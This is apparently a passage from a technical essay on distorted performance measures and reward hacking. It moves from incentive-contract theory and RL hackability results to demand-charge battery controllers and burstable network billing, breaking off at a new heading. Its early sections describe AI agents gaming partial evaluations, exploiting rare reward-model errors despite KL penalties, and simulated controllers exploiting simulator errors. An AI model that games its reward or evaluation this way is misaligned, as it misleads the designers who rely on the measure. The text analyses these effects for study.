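The size of the best bonus also depends on which tasks move the measure. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its risk, which is the noise in it, and its distortion, which is how poorly it aligns with what the employer values. The angle β between two vectors shows the distortion. One vector lists how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the measure, and the other lists how much it adds to the true value.

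Suppose the warehouse manager can either switch the heating to gas or switch off what nobody uses. In the earlier table both cut the bill equally, but gas produced only a third of the true saving. Let a unit of effort on either task take €3 off the bill, while the true saving is €1 for gas and €3 for switching off. The vectors are (3, 3) and (1, 3), so

cos β = (3×1 + 3×3) / (√18 × √10) ≈ 0.894

and the angle is about 27 degrees. If the manager's personal cost of effort is half the sum of the squared efforts, a manager who receives a share b of each euro off the bill puts 3b units into each task. The true saving is 12b and the effort costs 9b². The difference is largest at b = 2/3, where it is €4. A bonus based on the true saving would lead to efforts of 1 and 3 and a difference of €5. The ratio of €4 to €5 is 0.8, which is cos²β, and the same relation holds for any pair of vectors in this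 model when the measure has no noise. Paying out the whole bill saving, b = 1, would leave only €3.

Adding the diesel generator widens the angle to 82 degrees, because a unit of effort there takes €3 off the bill but raises the true cost by €3. The best bonus falls to a ninth of the bill saving and achieves about €0.17 of the possible €5. This one bad option makes the electricity bill almost useless as a basis for pay, even though the bill is still an exact record of grid electricity.

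Baker showed in 1992 that a measure can distort how people divide their effort between circumstances as well as between tasks. For example, a flat price per kilowatt-hour rewards a unit saved at midnight as much as one saved during the evening peak, so customers have no reason to focus on cutting use at the peak.

### The same model applied to AI evaluation

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies this theory to AI agents. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N aspects of quality, with diminishing returns to each, and its evaluation covers only K of them. The designer gives aspect i the weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives a covered aspect the weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

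- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for an aspect that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an aspect that it does not cover.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's own goals, drives the agent. The main proposition is that the agent never puts more effort into an aspect the evaluation doesn't cover than the designer would want, and puts in strictly less if every aspect gets some effort under both the agent's allocation and the designer's preferred one. The resulting quality is below the best possible. With a fixed budget, effort shifts towards aspects with a higher ratio of the agent's weight to the designer's, and this ratio is lowest for uncovered aspects.

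The loss can be small. Suppose two aspects are equally valuable, only one is covered, with r = 1, and quality on each is the square root of the effort put into it. The designer wants the agent to put five of its ten units of effort into each aspect. At λ = 0.5 the agent puts eight into the covered aspect and two into the other, which lowers total quality by only 5 percent. At λ = 0.9 it puts almost all ten into the covered aspect, which lowers total quality by 23 percent.

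The paper presents the result as following from a few axioms that no alignment researcher should be able to deny. One axiom is that an evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, but the proof uses the stronger assumption that the evaluation measures K aspects of quality separately and the others not at all. A single score equal to the designer's own weighted total also has fewer dimensions than quality, yet an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the designer wanted. Distortion therefore occurs when the compression uses the wrong weights, as in Baker's model, and not simply because an evaluation compresses many qualities into one number.

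The paper describes its main proposition as an instance of the 1991 result. It adds a *distortion index*, the agent's weight on an aspect divided by the designer's. Developers can often compute how a reward model responds to each aspect, so they could in principle estimate the index before releasing a system. The index identifies the neglected aspects, but the paper's rule that an index above 1 means too much effort, and below 1 too little, is unreliable because an aspect's index has to be compared with those of the other aspects. If r is 0.8 instead of 1 in the example at λ = 0.5, the covered aspect has an index of 0.9 but still receives 76 percent of the effort, when the designer wants 50.

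A second proposition concerns agents with many tools. If every pair of tools can interact, ten tools create 55 things to check and a hundred create 5,050. An evaluation that checks five things per tool covers 91 percent of them with ten tools and 10 percent with a hundred. The paper concludes that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit, but the falling coverage doesn't establish this. Some, perhaps many, of the unchecked interactions may hardly matter, and a single test of the final result can catch faults across many interactions at once. The paper reports no experiment on either proposition.

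### The loss from a plan that looks cheap

A computer program that plans ahead compares many possible plans and carries out the one with the lowest estimated cost. Let M(x) be the measured cost of plan x and T(x) its true cost. The planner chooses plan u, which minimises M, while plan v minimises T. The loss from choosing u can be split into three parts:

T(u) − T(v) = [T(u) − M(u)] + [M(u) − M(v)] + [M(v) − T(v)]

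The middle part is never positive, because no plan has a lower measured cost than u. Leaving it out gives

T(u) − T(v) ≤ [T(u) − M(u)] + [M(v) − T(v)]

The first bracket is how much the measure understates the cost of the chosen plan, and the second is how much it overstates the cost of the best one. For a manager who runs the generator when switching things off would have been best, the first bracket is €260 − €140 = €120 and the second is zero, so the bound equals the actual loss of €120. An omitted cost that is the same under every plan, such as the rent, appears in both brackets with opposite signs and cancels, so leaving it off the bill doesn't lead anyone to a worse plan, even if the cost is large.

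*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this inequality for planners that rely on a learned model of their surroundings. Such a model compresses what a robot sees into a short list of numbers and predicts how the robot's actions will change them. Here M is the predicted cost of a plan. Developers usually judge the model by its average prediction error on recorded data, which is a poor guide to either bracket.

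Suppose a model predicts the cost of 999 plans exactly, the cheapest of them at €100, but predicts €50 for one other plan that really costs €500. The average error over the thousand plans is only 45 cents, but the planner picks the mispredicted plan, which costs €400 more than the best one. If the model had overstated that plan's cost instead, the planner would have picked the €100 plan. You et al. call a plan that looks cheap but is actually bad a "hole". A planner that searches more plans is more likely to find one.

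Recorded data may not reveal a gap between the measured objective and the true cost. You et al. bound the planner's prediction error by a multiple of the average error if the planner only reaches situations that are well represented in the data. There is no bound once its actions lead outside the data, because a model can be perfect on every recorded case and wrong by any amount elsewhere.

You and colleagues also trained models for a simulated task in which an agent pushes an object into place. Three models with nearly the same prediction error succeeded in 78, 84 and 92 percent of trials. Across all runs on two tasks, the rank correlation with success was 0.02 for prediction error and 0.62 for a score based on the situations that the planner actually reached. However, choosing models by that score worked no better than choosing them by their success in trials. The evidence is limited because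 each setting had only three training runs, and they call for more. To fix the problem, they propose collecting data where the holes are or adding a penalty to the predicted cost of plans that lead far from the data.

### When two rewards can disagree

A designer might hope to find a measured objective with no holes, so that improving it never makes the true result worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is possible. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total rewards that a policy π can expect under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

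J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic and bedroom, the pair of objectives is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another for the robot but lower for the owner. If it earns points only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher for the robot than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower for the owner. They conclude that an omission is safe here as long as the omitted rooms are together worth less than any single remaining room. The first case is borderline because the kitchen is worth exactly as much as either other room. One choice can therefore score higher than another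 for the robot when the owner values them equally, but not when the owner finds it worse.

Even this safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. Suppose the robot earns points for the attic and bedroom, and compare two policies. The first cleans only the attic, half the time, which gives the robot and the owner 0.5 points each. The second always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time, which gives the robot 0.4 points and the owner 1.4. The first policy gives the robot a higher score but is much worse for the owner.

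Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, so each reward function has one direction in which it increases fastest. A stochastic policy can change by arbitrarily small amounts in any direction, so if the two directions differ, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other.

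The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the highest measured reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction. It changes for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward then has another, non-constant reward that ranks policies differently but is unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this proof, which requires that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees that a safe measured objective exists, but a given electricity bill may not be one.

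*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also covers the case where the reward is right but the model of the environment is wrong. The impossibility result still holds, so on any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction, two models that rank policies differently will reverse the order of some pair, unless one of them makes all policies equally good. The guarantee for finite sets does not hold. Limiting a battery controller to a short list of fixed schedules could therefore prevent exploitation of a suitably chosen reward, but there is no similar guarantee for a faulty simulator.

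*Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers hackability clearly too restrictive a standard and uses a looser definition to develop a training method. Hackability counts a pair of policies even if no training process would ever move from one to the other. It also treats both directions of disagreement alike, although an agent is unlikely to stumble on complex behaviour that scores poorly on the measured objective but very well on the true one. Skalse and colleagues recognise both problems and write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

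### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Whether training reaches a harmful policy depends on its path. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this path geometrically, representing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and the measured and true rewards each increase in a fixed direction. Training first moves roughly straight in the direction of the measured reward. If the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees, the true reward also rises. When training reaches a side of the shape, it can only move along that side, which may lower the true reward while the measured reward still rises.

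The warehouse is a two-dimensional example of the same effect if generator electricity costs €0.30 per kWh instead of €0.40. Each kWh the manager saves by switching things off is then truly worth €0.20, while each kWh from the generator loses €0.10. Only 300 of the daily 1,000 kWh are unnecessary. Both methods reduce the bill equally fast, so an optimiser that follows the bill increases them together.

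| Stage | Switched off | From the generator | Bill saving | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 kWh | 0 kWh | €0 | €0 |
| Nothing left to switch off | 300 kWh | 300 kWh | €120 | €30 |
| Bill at zero | 300 kWh | 700 kWh | €200 | −€10 |

The true saving rises until there is nothing left to switch off. After that, only the generator can cut the bill further, and the true saving turns into a loss.

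Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls as optimisation pressure increases. They used small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and made each measured reward by blending a random true reward with a second random reward. The pattern appeared in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, and drops were less likely when the angle between the true and measured rewards was small. The percentage depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for rewards that people write, but the results show that the pattern can occur without being designed in.

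The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training, which the Goldilocks theorem of Marklund and colleagues does not. The designer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop when the measured reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its fastest possible rate. In the warehouse the true angle is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 95 percent of the fastest rate. The second stage, with the generator alone, gains measured reward at 71 percent of that rate, so the rule stops the optimiser at the €30 peak. But a designer who believed the angle was at most 30 degrees would set the threshold at 50 percent and let the optimiser continue into the loss.

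With a correct θ, the rule prevented every drop in the experiments. It also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might start to fall. If an application can tolerate a moderate loss, training to the end could well give a better result.

### Rare, very large errors

Developers of language models limit optimisation pressure in a different way. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, and train the language model to raise the reward model's score. They also penalise answers that the original model would have been unlikely to give, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the trained and original models.

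*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the protection a penalty gives depends on how often very large scoring errors occur. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small penalty, while its average quality is no better than before.

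The new model can raise its average score for a small penalty by giving rare answers with enormous errors slightly more often. Suppose the original model gives an answer with an error above t with probability 1/t³. If 1 percent of the new model's answers have errors above 1,000, they add at least 10 points to its average score for a penalty of about 0.15. If instead one answer in 100,000 has an error above 1,000,000, the gain is still at least 10 points, but the penalty falls to about 0.0003. If the original probability were e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the penalty would be about 10 in both cases.

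When the tails are light and the error is independent of quality, weakening the penalty makes the average quality grow without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the score is right on average at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, answers of ordinary quality, between −1 and 1, have large random errors, and all others have none. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary answers with large positive errors, so choosing ever higher scores cannot raise the average quality beyond 1.

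Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching directly for text with extreme scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. Using the best text from the search 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, for a penalty of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it could have missed extreme errors. Light tails also don't rule out the ordinary over-optimisation that other researchers have measured in such models, which Kwa and colleagues suggest is explained by errors related to quality.

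If a bill can't fall below zero, a customer can save at most the whole bill, so no rare action produces an enormous measured saving. The cost that the bill leaves out may still be large.

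## Controllers trained to cut electricity demand charges

Several research groups have trained controllers on electricity bills with a demand charge. Their experiments help show when a controller trained only to lower the bill exploits the fact that drawing more power doesn't raise the demand charge as long as demand stays below the recorded peak. Few of the groups measured how this affected the grid.

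### The recorded peak

A bill with a demand charge has two variable parts:

bill = energy charge + μ × highest draw in the billing period

The energy charge covers every kilowatt-hour bought, less any payment for electricity sold back. The demand charge rate, μ, is a price per kilowatt. Con Edison, a New York utility, charges $42.80 per kW from June to September and $33.50 in other months, according to *Nonparametric Kernel Regression for Coordinated Energy Storage Peak Shaving with Stacked Services* (2026). The utility bills for average demand over the two highest consecutive 15-minute intervals, so a surge of a few seconds barely changes the charge.

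At a lower rate of $10 per kW, a building's demand charge might build up like this over the first five days of a month:

| Day | Highest draw that day | Record so far | Added to the demand charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 kW | 12 kW | $120 |
| 2 | 20 kW | 20 kW | $80 |
| 3 | 18 kW | 20 kW | $0 |
| 4 | 25 kW | 25 kW | $50 |
| 5 | 24 kW | 25 kW | $0 |

The last column adds up to $250, or $10 per kW of the highest draw, 25 kW. At the start of day 3 the highest draw so far is 20 kW, so going from 12 to 20 kW adds nothing to the demand charge, while going to 25 kW adds $50. The marginal demand price is zero up to the record and $10 per kW above it until the month ends or the building sets a new record. At 13.3 cents per kWh, an hour at 20 kW instead of 12 kW still adds $1.06 to the energy charge.

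Sen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Decision-Making Under Uncertainty for Vehicle-to-Building Systems* that utilities often count only the power drawn during peak hours, so a record draw at any other time doesn't raise the demand charge.

### A battery in an office building

Weber, Bušić and Zhu (2024), in *Reinforcement learning based demand charge minimization using energy storage*, trained a controller for a 27.3 kWh battery in an office building with solar panels at Solaize, France. They used 300 working days for training and 100 for testing, from two years of measurements at ten-minute intervals. They set the price of electricity at 19.36 cents per kWh from 6 to 9 in the morning and evening, and at 13.30 cents otherwise. The building could sell surplus electricity for 9.8 cents per kWh.

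Every ten minutes, the controller reads the time, the battery's charge, the building's electricity use minus its solar production, and the highest draw so far in the billing period. It then sets how fast the battery charges or discharges. The method is tabular, so it stores a separate value for each action in each of the about 90 million combinations of these four numbers.

Demand charges are awkward for reinforcement learning because the customer knows the final amount only at the end of the month. Sen and colleagues point out that a controller may act every 15 minutes and get the relevant feedback weeks later, so it is hard to work out which action caused the charge. Weber and colleagues avoid the delay by charging for each increase in the record when it happens:

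cost of a step = energy charge for the step + μ × max(0, p′ − p)

Here p is the record before the step and p′ is the record after it. As in the table, these payments add up to μ times the final peak, so the training cost matches the variable part of the bill. The free range below the record therefore comes from the tariff, not from a mistake in the reward.

To keep the problem small, they trained on single days, each starting at midnight with an empty battery, and worked out the best actions for every possible record. They did this for a monthly charge of $10 per kW and a daily charge of $0.50 per kW, which cost the same over 20 working days if every day has the same peak. In use, the record resets to zero every day under the daily charge and at the start of each month under the monthly one.

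Weber and colleagues describe two days under the monthly charge. On the first day of a month, the controller was cautious, and the building never drew more than 20 kW. On a mid-month day, with a 20 kW peak already on record, the controller was much less cautious. It drew more power before 6 a.m. and filled the battery, then used the stored energy during the expensive hours that followed.

Some of the early caution probably comes from training on single days. In the table above, drawing 13 kW instead of 12 kW on day 1 would not have changed the month's bill, because the building reached 20 kW on day 2 anyway. A controller trained on single days counts the extra kilowatt as a $10 loss.

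The average saving, compared with having no battery, was $3.34 a day under the daily charge and $3.10 under the monthly charge. The monthly figure hides large differences between the five test months. Weber and colleagues report the savings per working day, and since each kilowatt of monthly peak costs $0.50 per working day, we can work out how much the peak changed:

| Test month | Saving on energy, per day | Saving on demand charge, per day | Change in the month's peak |
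|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.34 | $5.00 | −10 kW |
| Second | $2.73 | $0.00 | none |
| Third | $2.34 | $0.00 | none |
| Fourth | $2.19 | −$0.50 | +1 kW |
| Fifth | $1.91 | −$0.50 | +1 kW |

The battery lowered the peak in only one month, and the demand charge rose in the last two. The total bill still fell in those two months because the energy savings were larger than the increase. The controller tracked the record peak in steps of 1 kW, so rounding may explain part of a 1 kW rise. Without the first month, the average saving would have been about $2.04 a day, all of it from energy.

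High draws were more frequent under the monthly charge than under the daily one. Weber and colleagues explain that the controller incurs no penalty for draws below a peak it has already reached, so after a high peak it has less incentive to limit its draw for the rest of the month. This explanation is more convincing because the monthly controller paid 20 times as much for each kilowatt of a new peak, which on its own should have made high draws rarer.

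With a daily reset, the free range lasts a day instead of a month. On day 5 in the first table, the draw of 24 kW is free under the monthly charge but costs $12 under the daily one, and each kilowatt less would save $0.50. However, the daily charge puts only a twentieth of the monthly price on the single worst peak. If the grid's costs depend mostly on that peak, a monthly charge gives customers a stronger reason to avoid it, at least until they have set a high record.

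These results come from one building and five test months. Weber and colleagues leave methods for continuous quantities to future work. They measured the building's draw and its bill but not the cost to the grid, so the experiment shows that a trained controller used the free range, but not that this made anyone worse off.

### The customer's peak and the grid's peak

Whether the free range is harmful depends on what else is happening on the grid. Challa and Jhala (2026) simulated this in *Impact of Grid-Interactive Data Center Microgrids on Grid Reliability*, using two data centres of 25 megawatts (MW) each on a standard test grid. Both had some generation of their own, and a battery discharged on a fixed schedule to cut the data centres' own peak by 20 percent. The simulation had no learned controller and no tariff.

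When the data centres' demand peaked at hour 10 and the rest of the grid's at hour 17, the battery cut the data centres' peak draw from the grid from 41.4 to 35.9 MW. At $10 per kW, that would take about $55,000 off a monthly demand charge. The system peak stayed at 289.7 MW because the battery was idle at hour 17. When Challa and Jhala moved the data centres' peak to hour 17, the same kind of schedule cut the system peak from 302.4 to 291.5 MW and removed the last remaining case of low voltage after a simulated power line failure.

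The system peak accounts for only part of the true cost. The local network also has to be large enough for its customers, and the Flemish energy regulator argues that a network operator's main costs depend on capacity rather than on the energy delivered. A lower peak at hour 10 might therefore save money on the local network even if it does nothing for the wider system. The result shows that a customer's own peak is a poor measure of the strain on the system unless the two peaks coincide.

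A charge based on a running maximum can be accurate if the true cost also depends on the maximum. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) uses almost the same penalty to train a controller for a battery that smooths the output of solar panels. The penalty applies only when the battery's power sets a new record, because the highest power determines how large a battery the owner must buy. Once the battery can deliver 20 kW, using 15 kW doesn't require a bigger one. It still causes wear, which a separate term in the reward penalises at every step.

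### Charges that depend on the whole grid's peak

Some grid operators and utilities use a coincident-peak charge instead, which depends on how much the customer draws when demand on the whole system is highest. Nobody knows for certain when that will be until the billing period ends. In *Mitigation of Coincident Peak Charges via Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Dowling and Zhang (2019) trained a small neural network to choose a customer's consumption under such a charge. Its inputs are the customer's current consumption, the highest system load so far and the number of periods left. Lower loads from earlier periods don't matter because they cannot be the peak.

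In their model, the customer is too small to affect the system. If n periods remain and each has the same independent chance q of staying below the highest system load so far, the chance that the next period sets the final peak is

(1 − qⁿ) / n

With three periods left and q = 0.8, this is about 16 percent. At a rate of $20 per kW, each kilowatt drawn in the next period has an expected cost of $3.25. If the system has already had a very high peak, so that q is 0.98, the expected cost falls to about $0.39. Using electricity becomes cheap again but rarely free, whereas under an ordinary demand charge a customer can be sure that a draw below its own previous peak adds nothing to the charge.

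Dowling and Zhang tested two revenue functions. As fewer periods remained, the network became less cautious with the first and more cautious with the second, probably because the customer with the second function lost little revenue by cutting back. The network earned more than a simple strategy that treats every period as equally likely to be the peak. The tests covered at most ten periods and used simulated loads.

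These charges track strain on the system more closely than charges on a customer's own peak do, but not perfectly. An hour in which system load reaches 99 percent of the eventual peak strains the grid almost as much as the peak hour, but electricity used in that hour doesn't increase the charge. *Design Considerations of a Coordinative Demand Charge Mitigation Strategy* (2022) notes that if enough customers avoid the expected peak hours, the peak can move to hours when load used to be low.

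### A data centre with two incentives

*A Singular Control Problem for Data Center Electricity Cost Minimization* (Carmona and Cui, 2026) models a data centre that faces a peak charge and can also earn money through demand response, a scheme that pays customers for keeping their load low at certain times. The load drifts towards a typical level with random fluctuations, and the operator can push it up or down. The model uses the data centre's own running maximum in place of its draw at the system peak, which the data centre would learn only long after the period ends. Carmona and Cui describe this substitute as not perfectly realistic but very useful in practice.

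In the simplest version, the peak charge is κ × (M − m), where κ is the rate, m is the record at the start of the period, and M is the record at the end. Weber and colleagues used the same charge. Whenever the load L is below a baseline B, the demand-response payment is Π × (B − L) per unit of time, where Π is the payment rate.

The payment rewards lower load in part of the range where the peak charge does not. In most of the numerical examples, the baseline is 0.95, the record starts at 1.0, and the scheme runs for about 40 percent of the period. An extra unit of load reduces the operator's payment if the load is below 0.95 while the scheme is running. Between 0.95 and 1.0, or below 1.0 at other times, the extra unit directly affects neither the payment nor the peak charge. It still raises the expected peak charge, because load changes gradually and a load near the record is more likely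 to exceed it soon.

Carmona and Cui trained a neural network with 41 parameters to control the load in simulations, using a version of the charge that rises with the square of the record. With a very high demand-response payment, the network reduced the load at almost the maximum rate in most situations. Without the payment, its behaviour changed sharply when the load reached the record. They explain that when the record is already high, cutting the load cannot undo the charge and can only lower later running costs and the risk of a higher record.

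They call these experiments preliminary. The model omits both the cost of serving the existing load and the data centre's income from computing, so it probably overstates how willing an operator would be to cut back. These omissions affect the size of the response more than the mechanism, because a charge on new demand records adds nothing to the bill for extra use below the current record, whatever the data centre earns.

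### What made the free range usable

The controller at Solaize could use the free range because it could reach it, observe where it ended and gain from it.

The controller could reach the range because the battery let it raise or lower the building's draw by up to 20 kW. In a building with no battery or flexible equipment, it couldn't change the draw. The range also doesn't exist at the start of the month, when the record is zero.

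The gain came from the energy prices. A full battery charged at 13.30 cents per kWh and used at 19.36 cents saves at most $1.65, before losses. Exceeding the record by 1 kW costs $10, so it makes sense for the controller to draw freely up to the record but not exceed it. If electricity cost the same all day and the building had no solar panels, filling the battery faster would save nothing, so the controller would have no reason to use the range.

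Weber and colleagues also tried a simple rule that charges the battery late in the day without exceeding that day's peak. The rule raised the average saving under the daily charge from $3.34 to $3.65, so being able to draw power up to the existing peak without raising the demand charge has some value even when it lasts only until midnight. The rule did not help under the monthly charge, where the saving was $3.10. The researchers suggest the battery charged faster in that case and lost more energy.

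The controller could observe the limit because the record was one of its four inputs. A controller doesn't have to be trained to do this. *Optimal Online Peak Minimization Using Energy Storage* (2021) presents a hand-designed algorithm with mathematical guarantees on its worst-case performance. For monthly charges, it includes an explicit rule never to discharge the battery to bring the draw below the month's record. The rule saves stored energy for a higher peak later, which is sensible for the customer and may not harm the grid.

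A controller without this information behaves differently. *Combined Peak Reduction and Self-Consumption Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (Peirelinck, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) trained one to switch household water heaters on and off under a capacity tariff planned for Flanders, Belgium. The tariff charges €47.78 a year for each kilowatt of a household's average monthly peak, and counts any monthly peak below 2.5 kW as 2.5 kW. Drawing up to 2.5 kW therefore never adds to the capacity charge, and neither does any draw below the month's peak so far.

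Peirelinck and colleagues trained their controller on a reward that differs from the bill. Whenever the heater runs, the controller loses reward for each kilowatt by which the household's net draw exceeds 2.5 kW, and gains reward for using the household's own solar power. It doesn't observe the household's highest draw so far that month. If the household has already reached 5 kW and now draws 4 kW with the heater on, the capacity charge doesn't rise, but the controller still loses 1.5 points. The reward therefore favors keeping the draw down all month.

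In simulations with data from five Dutch houses, the controller reduced the average monthly peak by 0.90 kW and the yearly bill by 14.5 percent, or about €78, compared with an ordinary thermostat. Compared with a fixed heating schedule, it saved about €22. A reward that ignores the free range can still lower the bill. Peirelinck and colleagues did not compare this reward with one based on the exact tariff, so the experiment doesn't show how much more the controller could have saved.

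Training can also fail to teach a controller how its actions affect the charge. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) tested a learned controller for a chilled-water tank that helps cool a simulated office building in Brisbane. The electricity price varied over the day, and a demand charge applied to the highest hourly draw of the week.

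| Controller | Weekly peak | Saving on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| No storage | 279 kW | none |
| Rule that limits the peak | 209 kW | 6.3% |
| Learned controller | 275 kW | 7.8% |
| Planning with perfect knowledge of the week | 236 kW | 17.4% |

The learned controller saved money by cooling the tank at midday, when electricity was cheap, but it hardly reduced the peak. Zhao and colleagues conclude that in 100,000 training steps it did not learn to relate its earlier decisions to the single hour that set the charge. A second training run saved only 4.0 percent, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The schedule with perfect knowledge also had a higher peak than the simple rule, even though its bill was much lower. Minimising a bill that includes a demand charge therefore does not necessarily minimise the peak, even with perfect knowledge of the weather and load.

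The same research group found that their controllers quickly exploited another kind of gap, which was any error in a simulated plant that provided physically impossible free cooling. Free cooling lowers the cost in the same hour, whereas the effect of a demand charge can appear days later, which may be why training found the free cooling so much more easily. Zhao and colleagues caught these errors by reporting how much cooling each controller had failed to deliver and how warm the supply had become, in effect a held-out measure.

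These studies differ in their buildings, tariffs and training methods, so comparing them can't show how much each condition matters. Weber and colleagues did not train a version of their controller without the record as an input. Doing so, with everything else unchanged, would directly test whether observing the record makes the difference.

### Water, hardware and extra demand

A controller can also raise costs that its objective omits entirely, such as water use. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, reviewed 63 papers to see what this kind of research measures. Of these, 28 were primary studies of control methods, for example for cooling or for scheduling computing work. The review found that:

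- none of the 28 counted water use
- none counted embodied carbon, meaning the emissions from making equipment and buildings
- 18 tested their methods only in simulation or on recorded data
- 5 had evidence from real equipment, including 3 from working data centres.

Of the 63 papers, nine counted water and six counted embodied carbon, but all of these were measurement or estimation studies, and none involved building a controller. Ullah and colleagues acknowledge that one person classified the papers from their abstracts, so they would have missed a study that mentions water only in its full text. Their search also returned at most ten results per query. The lack of controller papers in these counts is good evidence that water and embodied carbon are rarely a main concern in this research, but some controllers may still account for them.

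Of the two omissions, a controller can affect water use more directly than embodied carbon. Some cooling systems save electricity by evaporating water, so minimising electricity may favour using more water. Ullah and colleagues warn that this could increase withdrawals in places where water is scarce. Embodied carbon depends mostly on what the owner buys, so a controller that adjusts temperatures can affect it only indirectly, for example by wearing out equipment sooner.

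The savings at Solaize also leave out the cost of hardware. Weber and colleagues put the price of the battery at about $4,000. Saving $3.10 a day for 250 working days a year, it would pay for itself in about five years, not counting wear or weekend savings. The controller's objective doesn't include wear, so an extra charging cycle looks worthwhile even if it saves only a few cents.

None of the 28 control studies considered whether cheaper computing leads customers to buy more of it. Ullah and colleagues propose subtracting the energy used to meet this extra demand from the reported saving. Suppose a controller cuts a data centre's energy use from 100 to 90 MWh and the cost of computing falls by 10 percent. If each 1 percent fall in cost raises demand by half a percent, and energy use is proportional to demand, the data centre will use 94.5 MWh. More than half of the saving remains, and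 customers also get more computing, which may well be worth the additional energy. The size of the remaining saving depends heavily on how demand responds to cost, and none of the datasets in the reviewed papers provides an estimate of that response.

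## Controllers that use the free intervals in network bills

Internet service providers (ISPs) usually charge large customers for how fast they send data, in megabits per second (Mbps), rather than how much they send. The most common tariff, 95th-percentile billing, excludes the highest 5 percent of measurements, unlike an electricity demand charge. A customer can therefore send as much as the link will carry for about 36 hours a month at no extra charge. Engineers have built schedulers that use these hours, and one group has trained a neural network on such a bill.

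### How the bill works

Zhan, Ghamkhari and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Response to Burstable Billing under Demand Uncertainty*, describe the calculation for a 30-day month:

1. The provider records the customer's average rate in every five-minute interval, which gives 8,640 samples.
2. It discards the highest 5 percent, or 432 samples.
3. It multiplies the highest remaining rate by a price per Mbps.

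Some researchers bill the 432nd highest sample instead of the 433rd, which leaves 431 free intervals.

For simplicity, suppose a month has only 100 samples. A customer normally sends 100 Mbps but sometimes bursts to 1,000 Mbps, and the price is $1 per Mbps.

| Intervals with a burst | Billed rate | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 Mbps | $100 |
| 5 | 100 Mbps | $100 |
| 6 | 1,000 Mbps | $1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 Mbps | $1,000 |

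The first five bursts are free, but the sixth multiplies the bill by ten. After that, the customer can send 1,000 Mbps for the rest of the month at the same price, much as a building can draw power up to a peak it has already set without raising its peak-demand charge.

The marginal price of traffic is therefore zero in almost every interval. *TARDIS* (Clegg, Mykoniati and colleagues, 2014) points out that a small change in traffic affects the bill only if it falls in an interval at the billed rate. A customer can't identify that interval until the month is over, because later bursts can still change which samples the provider discards.

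### One load on 20 links

A customer with enough links can, in theory, avoid usage charges altogether. Suppose it has a constant load of 10,000 Mbps and 20 links, and sends the whole load over one link at a time, using each for 432 of the 8,640 intervals. The provider discards the 432 busy samples on each link, and the remaining samples are all zero, so all 20 usage bills are zero. A single link carrying the same load would cost $10,000 at $1 per Mbps. If only 431 intervals were free, the customer would need 21 links.

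Each of the 20 links must be able to carry the full load, so the providers have to supply 200,000 Mbps of capacity for 10,000 Mbps of traffic. The bills don't reflect any of this capacity.

Minimum commitments are one reason customers can't do this in practice. The network provider Zenlayer, for example, charges a fee for a committed rate and adds an overage fee for any billed usage above it. If each of the 20 links had a commitment of 1,000 Mbps at $1 per Mbps, the customer would pay $20,000 for the rotation, twice the cost of using one link. A commitment also creates its own free range, since usage below it adds nothing to the bill.

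Capacity is the other limit. A large cloud company might have 56 links to its most expensive ISPs, but if it can use each one freely only 5 percent of the time, the free intervals provide the capacity of fewer than three links on average. The company has to send the rest of its traffic during intervals that count toward the bill.

### Cascara

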